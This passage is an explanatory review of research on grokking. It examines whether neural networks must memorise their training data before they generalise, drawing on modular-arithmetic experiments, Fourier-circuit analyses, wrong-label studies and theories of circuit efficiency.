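# Is memorisation a necessary step towards generalisation? Experiments on grokking that try to skip it

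## Grokking, memorisation and what a test of necessity requires

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network starts to answer new examples correctly only long after it has learned all its training examples. A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to improve the answers on a set of training examples. A separate test set, not used in training, shows whether the network has learned a general rule. In most machine learning, training and test accuracy rise roughly together, or test accuracy levels off early and stays there. In grokking, test accuracy stays near the level of guessing for thousands of steps after training accuracy has reached 100%, then climbs to nearly 100% with no change in the data or the training procedure.

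The name comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI. In *Grokking*, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations, similar to a multiplication table with blanks. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took close to a million, with very little sign of improvement before step 100,000. The team picked the settings of that run to show how late the rise can come, and most of their other runs were much shorter. The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network fitted its training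 examples but never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

That last result shows that memorising is not sufficient for generalising. Whether it is necessary is harder to say, because three hypotheses are consistent with the network fitting the training data before it learns the rule. Memorisation may build something the rule needs (the step hypothesis). It may run alongside the learning of the rule without contributing to it, and finish first only because it is quicker (the side-effect hypothesis). Or it may delay the learning of the rule by getting in the way (the obstacle hypothesis).

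### An ordinary run on modular addition

Most later experiments use modular addition, in which the network is given a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic is the case where p = 12. Many experiments copy a run from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which used p = 113. That gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, of which a random 30%, about 3,830, were used for training and the rest for testing. Guessing would score below 1%. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can't tell from the input that 5 comes after 4.

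Over roughly the first 1,400 steps the error on the training pairs falls to almost nothing, while test accuracy stays low. Then comes a plateau of some 8,000 steps during which, on the accuracy curves, nothing happens. At around step 10,000 test accuracy rises to near 100%. The plateau, with training accuracy near 100% and test accuracy near chance, is the memorisation phase. (Nanda and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the first 1,400 steps.)

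Three numbers summarise a run: the fitting time, when training accuracy passes a threshold; the generalisation time, when test accuracy does; and the delay between them. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, set both thresholds at 99%. In their reference run, with p = 97 and a fifth of the pairs used for training, the fitting time was 1,000 steps and the generalisation time 33,000, a delay of 32,000. When they ran the same network from five random starting points, the delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one of the five did not generalise within 400,000 steps.

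Whether a run counts as grokking also depends on the thresholds used. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) count from the first step at which each accuracy curve reaches 100%, and show a run that fits in under 300 steps and generalises at about 7,000. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) use 90% and reserve the word grokking for delays of at least 1,000 steps. They class shorter delays as "comprehension". By that rule, a network that fits at step 200 and generalises at step 1,100 does not count as grokking, although it fitted the training data for 900 steps without generalising.

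In Manir and Rupa's reference run, test accuracy first levelled off at about 20%. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. The network's design probably explains the gap. It adds the embeddings of a and b (the lists of numbers that represent the two input symbols) before it does anything else, so every later layer receives the same input for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. The training set contains a fifth of the table, so about a fifth of the test pairs appear in it in reverse order. A network that had only memorised its training examples would therefore score about 20%.

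### The rule that replaces the table

Researchers know in some detail how a network implements the rule for modular addition that it learns late in training. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a trained transformer and found that it represents numbers as angles on circles and adds the angles, a method known as the Fourier solution.

When p = 7, for example, the circle has seven equal parts of about 51.4°, and the number n has the angle n × 51.4°. To compute 3 + 6, we add 154.3° and 308.6° to get 462.9°. After one full turn, this is 102.9°, the angle of 2, which is also the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The wrap-around that makes modular addition awkward as arithmetic happens automatically on a circle.

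A network's embeddings represent each angle by its sine and cosine. Its middle layers combine these using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching identity for the sine. The last layer gives every candidate answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. The score is highest, at 1, when c and a + b coincide on the circle. The network can repeat the procedure with the numbers laid out around the circle in larger strides, so that n gets the angle 2n × 51.4°, and add the scores. Each stride length is called a frequency.

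| Candidate answer to 3 + 6 (mod 7) | Score with one frequency | Score with two frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads its neighbours by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. For p = 113, a single frequency of stride one would give a lead of less than 0.002, so several are useful. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined relied on five. The procedure does not depend on which pairs were in the training set, so it works on all pairs. Liu and colleagues saw the same structure appear in a transformer with p = 53. A two-dimensional projection of its embeddings showed no pattern while the network could answer only its training pairs, but the embeddings lay on a circle once it generalised.

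The usual explanation for why training moves away from a solution that already answers every training example is based on the size of the weights. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Weight decay is a training rule that penalises a large norm by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a lookup table needs a larger norm as the training set grows, because it must store nearly every additional example, while a rule needs the same norm however many examples it covers. With enough data, the rule gives equally confident answers with a smaller norm, so weight decay favours it. *Omnigrok* (2022) likewise places the overfitting solutions above a critical weight norm.

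Nanda and colleagues found that the sum of squared weights fell slowly during the plateau, then steeply as test accuracy rose. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so grokking does not always require it.

### Three things called memorisation

The word covers at least three different things in this literature, and an experiment can remove one of them and leave the others.

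Memorisation most often means a gap between the accuracy curves, with high accuracy on training examples and low accuracy on test examples. Anyone can measure this gap without examining the network's internals. Memorisation can also mean a memorising circuit, a part of the network's weights that answers training examples individually and fails on new ones, whereas a generalising circuit computes the rule. A third meaning is the storage of individual facts, which a system needs in order to know facts that follow from no rule. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a paper on language models, cites Feldman (2020) for the claim that memorising rare examples may be necessary for the best performance. That claim is about what the finished system contains, so it could be true even if no network ever needed to pass through a memorisation phase.

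Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, separated the three using wrong labels. They trained small networks on modular addition after replacing the answers to a share of the training examples, 35% in their main illustrations, with random ones. No rule yields those answers, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them. Without weight decay or similar measures, the networks reached close to 100% accuracy on both the training set, wrong labels included, and the test set, so they memorised a great deal with almost no gap between training and test accuracy.

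Doshi and colleagues then sorted the neurons by how closely their weights follow a single frequency of the Fourier solution. Removing the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong labels and left test accuracy high. When they removed the most periodic ones first, test accuracy fell but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The memorising and generalising circuits were in largely separate neurons of the same network. With weight decay, test accuracy reached 100% but training accuracy settled near 65%, because the networks gave the true answers to the examples with false labels.

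Training and test accuracy curves that rise together do not prove the absence of a memorising circuit. Fitting the training set is also not the same as memorising it, because a network that has learned the rule will fit correctly labelled training data too. High training accuracy will therefore accompany generalisation on clean data whether or not memorisation is necessary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a 2026 preprint, avoids this ambiguity in another way, by timing memorisation on a separate set of random labels, where there is no rule to find.

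Test error can also fall late in training without any memorisation. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network trained on noisy data, too simple to memorise its examples. With few samples, its training error levels off well below its test error, and later both drop abruptly. The preprint concludes from this that memorisation is "not a necessary ingredient" of grokking. However, the training error on that plateau is far from zero, so the result is related to grokking but doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires training accuracy near 100%.

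All of this assumes a task small enough to have a single plateau. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no point in the pretraining of large language models at which a model had memorised most of its data but not yet generalised. The models learnt different data at different times, and the delay before performance improved on related test questions also varied.

### Necessity as a counterfactual

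If memorisation is necessary for generalisation, a network that never memorises will not generalise. Testing this means preventing the network from memorising, changing nothing else, and seeing whether it still learns the rule.

Manir and Rupa call memorising the training set "a prerequisite for grokking", because their networks neither fitted their training examples nor generalised under strong weight decay. If grokking means generalising long after fitting, this is true by definition, but it leaves open whether a network can generalise without memorising first. The failed runs do not help answer that question. A network that had found the rule would have high training accuracy, so one that cannot reach high training accuracy cannot have found the rule, whether or not memorisation is necessary. The weight decay may have been too strong for the networks to learn any solution.

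Suppose an experimenter blocks memorisation alone. The step hypothesis predicts that the network will never learn the rule, or will learn it only if something else supplies the missing part. A weaker version, in which memorisation helps but isn't necessary, predicts that the network will generalise later. The side-effect hypothesis predicts an unchanged generalisation time, with the delay disappearing because the network fits the training data later, when it generalises. The obstacle hypothesis predicts that the network will generalise sooner. A delay of zero is compatible with both the side-effect and obstacle hypotheses, so only the generalisation time, compared with that of an untreated network, can distinguish them.

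A simulation by Varma and colleagues shows that generalisation can be delayed even when memorisation is not a step towards it. Their model had two ready-made lookup tables, one right everywhere and one right only on the training examples, and training adjusted how strongly each counted. The generalising table was complete from the start, so the memorising table played no part in building it. Test error still dropped late, as in grokking, when the generalising table gained strength more slowly. When both tables could gain strength equally fast, test error fell along with training error. Because Varma and colleagues wrote both tables by hand, the simulation shows only that the curves can be explained without assuming that memorisation is a step towards generalisation. A real network has to build its generalising circuit, and memorisation might play a part in that.

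If a network generalises after an intervention that actually prevented memorisation, then memorisation was not necessary in that case. A failure to generalise is less conclusive, because the intervention may have broken something else. One clean counterexample refutes the claim that memorisation is always necessary, but memorisation could still be necessary for another task or another kind of network.

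In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, for example, Yildirim (2026) forced all the vectors passed between a transformer's layers to have the same length, so that only their direction could carry information. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, training and test accuracy then rose together from the start. Yildirim also applied the constraint to composing permutations of five objects, a task in which the order of the two inputs matters and whose known solutions do not use circles. On this task, the networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but none generalised within the training time.

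### Four checks on an experiment

Whether a given experiment has really tested necessity depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Did training accuracy ever run ahead of test accuracy? A summary that says "no delay" may hide a short phase, either because the definition tolerates one, as with the 1,000 steps of Liu and colleagues, or because the experimenter recorded accuracy too seldom. The times in Manir and Rupa's results are all multiples of 1,000 steps. At that resolution a memorisation phase of a few hundred steps would be invisible.

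2. Was a memorising circuit present anyway? The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on wrong labels show why matching curves cannot answer this. It takes a look inside, by removing neurons or by tracking how much of the training performance depends on the rule. Yildirim's permutation networks bear on it too. They memorised under the very constraint that abolished the gap on addition, so the constraint does not make memorising impossible in general.

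3. Did the intervention supply what memorisation might have supplied? In one variant Yildirim set ten dimensions of the embeddings in advance to sines and cosines at five frequencies, which is a good part of the Fourier solution. If a network with this head start skips the plateau, the circular embeddings were enough to make the plateau superfluous. But if the use of memorisation in an ordinary run is to help produce such embeddings, the experiment has replaced memorisation rather than done without it, and the step hypothesis survives.

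4. Was there a control with the same intervention but the wrong content? Setting embeddings by hand also changes their size and regularity, and either might speed up training whatever the embeddings encode. A good control keeps the same sines and cosines and assigns them to the numbers in shuffled order, so that the circle no longer matches addition. (A different frequency would not do as wrong content: when p is prime, any frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives a valid circle.) Yildirim's permutation task serves a similar purpose and rules out the idea that the constraint helps with everything, but it changes the task along with the fit between task and constraint.

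An earlier generalisation time is not on this list, although papers often report it as their main result. Generalisation time responds to almost every setting. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a formula to the results:

generalisation time ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × learning rate^−0.50 × weight decay^−0.64

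On this formula, doubling the data makes generalisation about four times faster, doubling the weight decay about 1.6 times, the learning rate 1.4 times and the width of the network 1.2 times. Doubling all four would make it about eleven times faster if the formula held that far, but it accounts for 73% of the variation, and grokking disappears once weight decay reaches about 1. Even a speed-up of that size doesn't show whether training accuracy still ran ahead of test accuracy on the way. Yildirim likewise points out that networks still memorise first and generalise afterwards under a 2024 method by Lee and colleagues, which filters the updates to the weights and speeds grokking up as much as fifty times.

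The delay can mislead in the opposite direction. An intervention that only slows fitting of the training set shortens the delay without making the network generalise any sooner. If the fitting time in Manir and Rupa's reference run had risen from 1,000 to 30,000 steps and the network had still generalised at step 33,000, the delay would have shrunk from 32,000 to 3,000 steps.

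## What inspection of trained networks shows

A test accuracy curve shows when a network starts to answer new examples correctly, but not when it starts to build the rule behind those answers. Researchers can find that out by examining the weights during training or by removing parts of the finished network. These methods show what a network contains and when each part appears, but they give weaker evidence about whether memorisation is necessary, because they don't prevent the network from memorising.

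### Progress during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered their transformer and found that it relied on five frequencies of the Fourier solution: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They could then go back and measure how much of the network's output came from those frequencies at each stage of training.

The network gives each candidate answer a score for every pair of inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites the scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, and an experimenter can delete some of the waves and see how the answers change. Nanda and colleagues tracked how these deletions affected the loss, a measure of error that also depends on the network's confidence.

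The restricted loss measures the network's error when only a constant and the waves that belong to the five key frequencies are kept. If this loss is low, the rule gives the right answers without help from the rest of the network. The excluded loss measures the network's error on its training examples when those waves are deleted. If this loss is low, the network can answer its training examples without the rule. The excluded loss relies on the assumption that a lookup table has no preferred frequencies and so is hardly affected by deleting a few waves out of thousands.

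| Phase (steps) | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (0–1,400) | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | flat, near zero | flat, high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup (9,400–14,000) | near zero | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the first phase, the network learned its training examples without using the five frequencies. In the second, the accuracy curves stayed flat, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network came to depend on the rule even for examples it had already memorised. The generalising circuit therefore grew during the plateau. Test accuracy jumped only in the third phase, when, according to the team, weight decay removed what was left of the memorising circuit.

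That timing gives some support to a mild form of the obstacle hypothesis, in which the memorising circuit masks a rule that the network has largely built. But the restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the rule was still improving when test accuracy rose. The two measures can't show how much of the rise came from this improvement and how much from removing the memorising circuit. The order of the first two phases doesn't show whether the rule needed memorisation, because memorisation could also have come first simply by being quicker.

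The measures also depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies that the finished network used. A high restricted loss at step 1,000 shows that these five were not yet producing the answers, but the network could have been developing waves at other frequencies that later disappeared. The team partly addressed this by measuring how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever those were. This concentration barely changed in the first phase, which makes substantial hidden progress during that phase unlikely.

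In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. The frequency that is strongest at the start, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until the neuron responds to it alone. When the training set leaves out part of the addition table, He, Wang and colleagues describe memorisation as a "perturbed" version of this competition between frequencies. In two further stages, weight decay then removes the leftover noise and refines the winning waves.

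If they are right, the network selects frequencies for the rule while it memorises. This fits the step hypothesis only loosely, because it doesn't show that storing examples causes one frequency to dominate. Neurons also settled on single frequencies when the network trained on the complete table, as it did in most of their experiments.

### Different neurons before and after

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found that, on a task called sparse parity, the neurons that memorise do not gradually turn into the neurons that generalise. Such a change might be expected if memorisation built the rule. Each input is a string of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at three positions. These positions are the same in every string, and the network has to discover them. If they are 2, 9 and 30, a string with −1, +1 and −1 in those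 places has the answer +1, whatever the other 37 numbers are. Networks with 1,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 such strings, first fitted their training examples while test accuracy stayed near chance (50%). Later, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed the smallest as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The number of neurons they had to keep fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final counts were 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Three numbers can have eight combinations of signs, so a network could use one neuron for each. The team also worked out a version with six neurons. They suggested that the networks use something like these constructions but did not confirm it.

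On average, the surviving neurons had about the same weight norm as the other neurons until shortly before the jump, when their norms began to grow rapidly. The norms of the neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly before the jump and then shrank. After the jump, the surviving neurons alone could reproduce the network's predictions. On this task, then, the network does not make its generalising circuit by reshaping its memorising circuit.

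Merrill and colleagues also caution that the early network is "not exactly memorizing". They trained transformers on the tasks of Power and colleagues. Before grokking, test accuracy was close to zero on division but well above chance on addition, at the level a network would reach by looking up reversed pairs, as in Manir and Rupa's reference run. They conclude that the network learns that order doesn't matter before it learns to add. Some generalisation can therefore happen during what looks like memorisation on the accuracy curves.

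### Sorting neurons by periodicity

In the parity experiment, a neuron counts as generalising because it survives to the end. Doshi and colleagues provide a more direct test by putting wrong labels into the training data, which a network can reproduce only from memory. They trained a network on modular addition with p = 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs, so with 35% wrong labels it had about 1,650 false answers to learn. The network had two layers and 500 neurons, each of which squares its input. An exact formula gives weights that solve modular addition in this type of network, and with those weights every neuron is a pure wave.

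To score how close a trained neuron comes to a pure wave, Doshi and colleagues borrowed the inverse participation ratio (IPR) from physics. They take the 97 weights that connect the neuron to the possible values of a, and use a Fourier transform to find the strength xₖ of each wave in them. Then

IPR = Σ|xₖ|⁴ / (Σ|xₖ|²)²

If the strength is spread evenly over n waves, the IPR is 1/n, so it is 0.1 for ten waves and 0.01 for all 97. A single pure wave has an IPR between 0.5 and 1, depending on how one writes the transform. A neuron's IPR is the average of the IPRs of its weights from a, its weights from b and its weights to the output.

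In networks trained without weight decay, the neurons' scores had two peaks, one low and one high. Removing neurons showed that the low-scoring group stores the wrong labels and the high-scoring group computes the rule.

When Doshi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons first, accuracy on the correctly labelled training examples fell before accuracy on the wrong labels did. The non-periodic neurons therefore seem to store mainly the exceptions, while the network answers ordinary examples largely by the rule. During the plateau, a network has memorised correct examples as well, so the memorising part of the finished network differs from the earlier one and is limited evidence about it.

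In networks with little or no weight decay, the neurons that memorise also contribute slightly to computing the rule. The periodic neurons produce small unwanted terms alongside the right answer, and the non-periodic neurons, which memorise, help to cancel them. Removing the non-periodic neurons affects the test loss but leaves test accuracy almost unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score.

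Weight decay changed the balance between the two groups. With the same data and the same 35% of wrong labels, Doshi and colleagues found four outcomes:

| Weight decay | Wrong labels the network reproduces | Final test accuracy | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | near 100% | periodic and non-periodic groups |
| 5 | some | near 100% | more of them periodic |
| 15 | almost none | near 100% | almost all periodic |
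| 20 | almost none | chance | weights shrink towards zero after the network has learned the rule |

Doshi and colleagues report that training with regularisation went through two stages. The network first reached high accuracy on both the training and the test set, and only then unlearned the wrong labels, with training accuracy dropping abruptly from 100% to about 65%. At a weight decay of 15, the finished network looks as if it had never memorised anything. A finished network that shows no sign of memorisation is therefore no evidence that it skipped memorising.

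The sequence also bears on the obstacle hypothesis, because test accuracy was already high while the network still reproduced the wrong labels. It therefore did not have to discard what it had memorised before it could generalise. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, test accuracy jumped during cleanup. The two results are compatible if a memorising circuit can delay the rise in test accuracy in some networks but cannot prevent it in all of them.

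Even a network that gives the true answer to a mislabelled example may still store the false one. At a weight decay of 5, removing the periodic neurons made the network reproduce more of the wrong labels. The non-periodic neurons had stored these labels, but the outputs of the periodic neurons had outweighed theirs. Doshi and colleagues saw something similar with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the outputs of neurons during training. Networks trained with it did not reproduce the wrong labels. They kept their non-periodic neurons but had learned to reduce those neurons' outputs.

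When Doshi and colleagues trained the same type of network without wrong labels, the scores of the neuron population as a whole shifted from low before grokking to high afterwards. A network doesn't gain neurons during training, so many of the neurons present during memorisation must have become periodic later. The Fourier solution also uses a far larger share of a network's neurons than the solution to sparse parity does. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, a single frequency accounted for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, whereas sparse parity used six or eight neurons out of 1,000. Whether a network reuses its memorising neurons seems to depend on how many neurons the rule takes up. However, reuse alone doesn't support the step hypothesis, because a neuron may lose everything it had stored before it becomes periodic.

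### How far the separation goes

Doshi and colleagues conclude that the network assigns "distinct and independent sub-networks" to the rule and to the wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, a May 2026 preprint by Liu and Lu, supports only part of this conclusion. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs for p = 113, with wrong labels on up to 80% of the training examples. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps. The neurons used the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from a single random starting point.

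Liu and Lu tried to recover the rule from these networks in two ways. The first was pruning, as in the earlier study. They ranked the neurons by IPR or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of examples. The second, frequency filtration, kept every neuron but removed all of its waves except the strongest.

With heavy label noise, the networks performed poorly on new examples, but filtration brought test accuracy close to 100%, even when 80% of the labels were wrong. The waves it removed contained most of the memory of those wrong labels. Pruning helped much less, and mainly when few labels were wrong. Filtering only the neurons that pruning had kept worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule.

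Filtration forces every neuron into the single-wave shape that the Fourier solution requires, but these waves add numbers only if they also line up. In each neuron, the shift of the wave for a plus the shift of the wave for b must equal the shift of the output wave. Liu and Lu found that the filtered neurons approximately met this condition, although less closely as the share of wrong labels increased. Filtration does not align the shifts, so the network must have learned this part of the solution itself.

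In both studies, the most periodic neurons contribute most to generalisation. In wide networks, Liu and Lu could also choose two non-overlapping sets of neurons, one that generalised best and one that reproduced the wrong labels. The studies differ on whether each neuron has only one role. In Liu and Lu's networks, many neurons combine a wave associated with the rule with a residue associated with the memorised labels.

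The studies probably disagree partly because their tests differed in difficulty. The network that Doshi and colleagues pruned already had a test accuracy near 100%, so pruning only had to preserve it. Under heavy noise, pruning had to restore lost accuracy, and any memorisation left in the remaining neurons would lower it. The networks also differed in how their neurons transform inputs and in the loss they minimised. Neither study shows that memorisation and generalisation generally occupy separate neurons. Memorisation and generalisation separate more reliably by frequency, at least for modular addition, but the separation was only partial in a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, but the network still reproduced 36.8% of the wrong labels.

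Networks trained on tasks other than arithmetic may also contain a rule hidden behind memorised answers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels until most of the classifiers fitted the training set almost perfectly. They then classified test images by comparing the activity in one of the inner layers with that layer's typical activity for each class. In all but one of their settings, at least one layer gave significantly better test accuracy than the network's own answers. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results, because images of the same class already resemble each other, and the inner layers may have preserved that resemblance without learning a rule.

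In some networks the two circuits overlap, and memorisation builds on the circuit that computes the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. They measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000, the network gave the true digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the true answers to them. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, Du and colleagues could read the true digit from a middle layer in about half of these cases, before later layers replaced it with the false one.

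Their second task was to answer questions that combine two facts from the training data, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" The network has to work out who the mentor is to answer correctly, but it could recall a memorised wrong answer without doing so. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal state, it also became worse at recalling the wrong answers. Here memorisation depended on the generalising circuit, the reverse of what the step hypothesis claims. Du and colleagues point out that grokking follows a different order, so their finding does not refute the step hypothesis for modular addition. But it shows that circuits can share parts, and that sharing alone doesn't show which circuit depends on the other.

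### Whether the parts develop independently

If the side-effect hypothesis is true, we would expect to find separate circuits for memorisation and generalisation in a finished network. Separate circuits are also compatible with the other two hypotheses, since one circuit may have helped or hindered the other during training. Removing the memorising circuit at the end doesn't show that the network could have learned to generalise without it.

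The most direct evidence on development comes from *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, an October 2026 preprint that shares two authors with Liu and Lu's study. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on 80% of all pairs, with a tenth of the training labels wrong, and measured what made each neuron grow or shrink. The training examples push a neuron's weight norm up or down, and weight decay always pulls it down. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were highly periodic.

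Wang and colleagues then measured how much of the push on the 100 most periodic neurons came from correctly labelled examples and how much from mislabelled ones. Almost all of it came from the correctly labelled examples. Storing wrong labels therefore contributed almost nothing directly to the growth of the generalising circuit, as the side-effect hypothesis predicts.

This still does not show that the circuits developed independently. A network can also memorise correctly labelled examples, which are the only kind in an ordinary grokking run. Dividing the push by label cannot separate the effect of memorising a correct example from the effect of learning the rule from it. The push from an example also depends on how wrong the network's current answer is, and every neuron contributes to that answer. Memorising neurons can therefore influence the growth of periodic neurons even if they share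 no weights.

The parity experiment shows how this could work. Merrill and colleagues used a loss that is exactly zero for any example the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, so such examples no longer change the weights. Since weight decay can only shrink a neuron, the six or eight generalising neurons could grow only through examples whose margin was too small. Once the network had fitted its training set, these were examples that had never reached a sufficient margin, or whose margin had fallen as weight decay shrank the memorising neurons. The growth of the generalising neurons therefore depended on how well the memorising neurons fitted the training examples, although the two groups were largely distinct.

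Inspection doesn't reveal whether the memorising neurons help or hinder learning the rule, because the same finished network could result from any of three histories. The neurons may hinder learning by fitting the training examples early, which removes errors from which the network would otherwise have learned the rule sooner. They may help if a low training error leaves weight decay free to reorganise the weights. If both effects are small, memorisation is a side effect.

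## What theory says about when a delay must appear

If its assumptions hold, a theory of training can show whether memorisation helps or hinders learning the rule, because it specifies what makes each part of the network grow. Four theories of grokking explain the delay by different causes: the weight norm each circuit requires, slow change in the network's internal representations, the time weights take to shrink, and random escape from a poor solution.

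### Two circuits with different costs

In the theory of Varma and colleagues, a circuit is efficient if it gives the right answer a high score with a small weight norm. Training pushes the score up, because more confident right answers lower the training loss, while weight decay pulls the weights down. A more efficient circuit is stronger when these two forces balance. In this theory, grokking requires the network to have both a memorising and a generalising circuit that can answer the training examples. The generalising circuit must also be more efficient and grow more slowly than the memorising one.

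To show that these ingredients are sufficient, the team built the simulation with two ready-made lookup tables. The score of each candidate answer is

score = w_G × G + w_M × M

The generalising table, G, is 1 for the right answer to every example and 0 for all other answers. The memorising table, M, is the same on training examples, but on test examples it is 1 for a wrong answer. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, w_G and w_M. To control how fast these grow, the team wrote each strength as a product, w = u × v, and trained u and v separately, so that u changes at a rate proportional to v. For both tables, u starts at 0, but v starts at 1 for M and 0.005 for G. At first, w_G therefore grows 40,000 times more slowly than w_M, because its u grows 200 times more slowly and is multiplied by a v that is 200 times smaller.

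| Cheaper table | Faster table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| generalising | memorising | test loss falls late; the generalising table starts to grow noticeably by step 2,500 |
| memorising | memorising | test loss never falls |
| generalising | neither | test loss falls together with training loss |

None of these variants removes the memorising table, but the equations imply that the model would generalise sooner without it. The training loss pushes w_G up in proportion to the remaining error on the training examples, so w_G grows slowly once w_M is large and little error remains. If w_M were fixed at zero, the error would stay large until w_G had grown, and w_G would grow faster. This result is partly built into the simulation, because the generalising table is complete from the start.

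For real networks, the theory's main prediction is that there is a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, because only the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues tested this premise with networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced memorising networks by training on random labels, and generalising networks by training on large datasets and keeping those in which more than 95% of the output came from the Fourier solution. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score, and the generalising networks did not. The results varied considerably with the random starting point, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

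If there is a critical dataset size, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for p = 113, then continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Ungrokking set in sharply below a certain subset size, which did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, since changing the weight decay does not change which circuit is more efficient. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave similar results.

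In ungrokking, a network moves from the rule to a lookup table, so memorisation is not only an early stage of learning. This doesn't refute the step hypothesis, which is about how a network first learns the rule. A comparison of networks that start with the rule and networks that start from random weights is more relevant to that question. Networks that already had the rule ended at around 70% test accuracy after further training on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a similar level. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. On small subsets, networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. A better solution therefore existed, but ordinary training, which begins by memorising, did not reach it. Either the memorised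 solution held back the networks that started from random weights, or the rule is hard to learn from so few examples in any case.

Near the critical dataset size, the transition to generalisation can stall. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, an outcome the team calls semi-grokking. Another, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% for ten million steps before it reached 100%. The team suspects that a network can contain several generalising circuits, and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn.

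But the two circuits do not compete for the whole of training. In one ordinary run, the team estimated how much each circuit contributed to the score of the right answer. Between steps 200 and 1,500, after the network had fitted its training examples, both contributions rose while the weight norm fell. Weight decay may first have removed weights that neither circuit needed. The estimates are rough because they tend to include some of the memorising circuit's output in the generalising circuit's contribution.

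The theory relies on weight decay, although Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm itself may also favour efficient circuits. They do not explain why the generalising circuit grows more slowly, and whether memorisation is necessary depends on the reason. If the circuit grows slowly because it needs parts that memorisation builds, the step hypothesis could be true within this theory.

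### Why early training can fit without generalising

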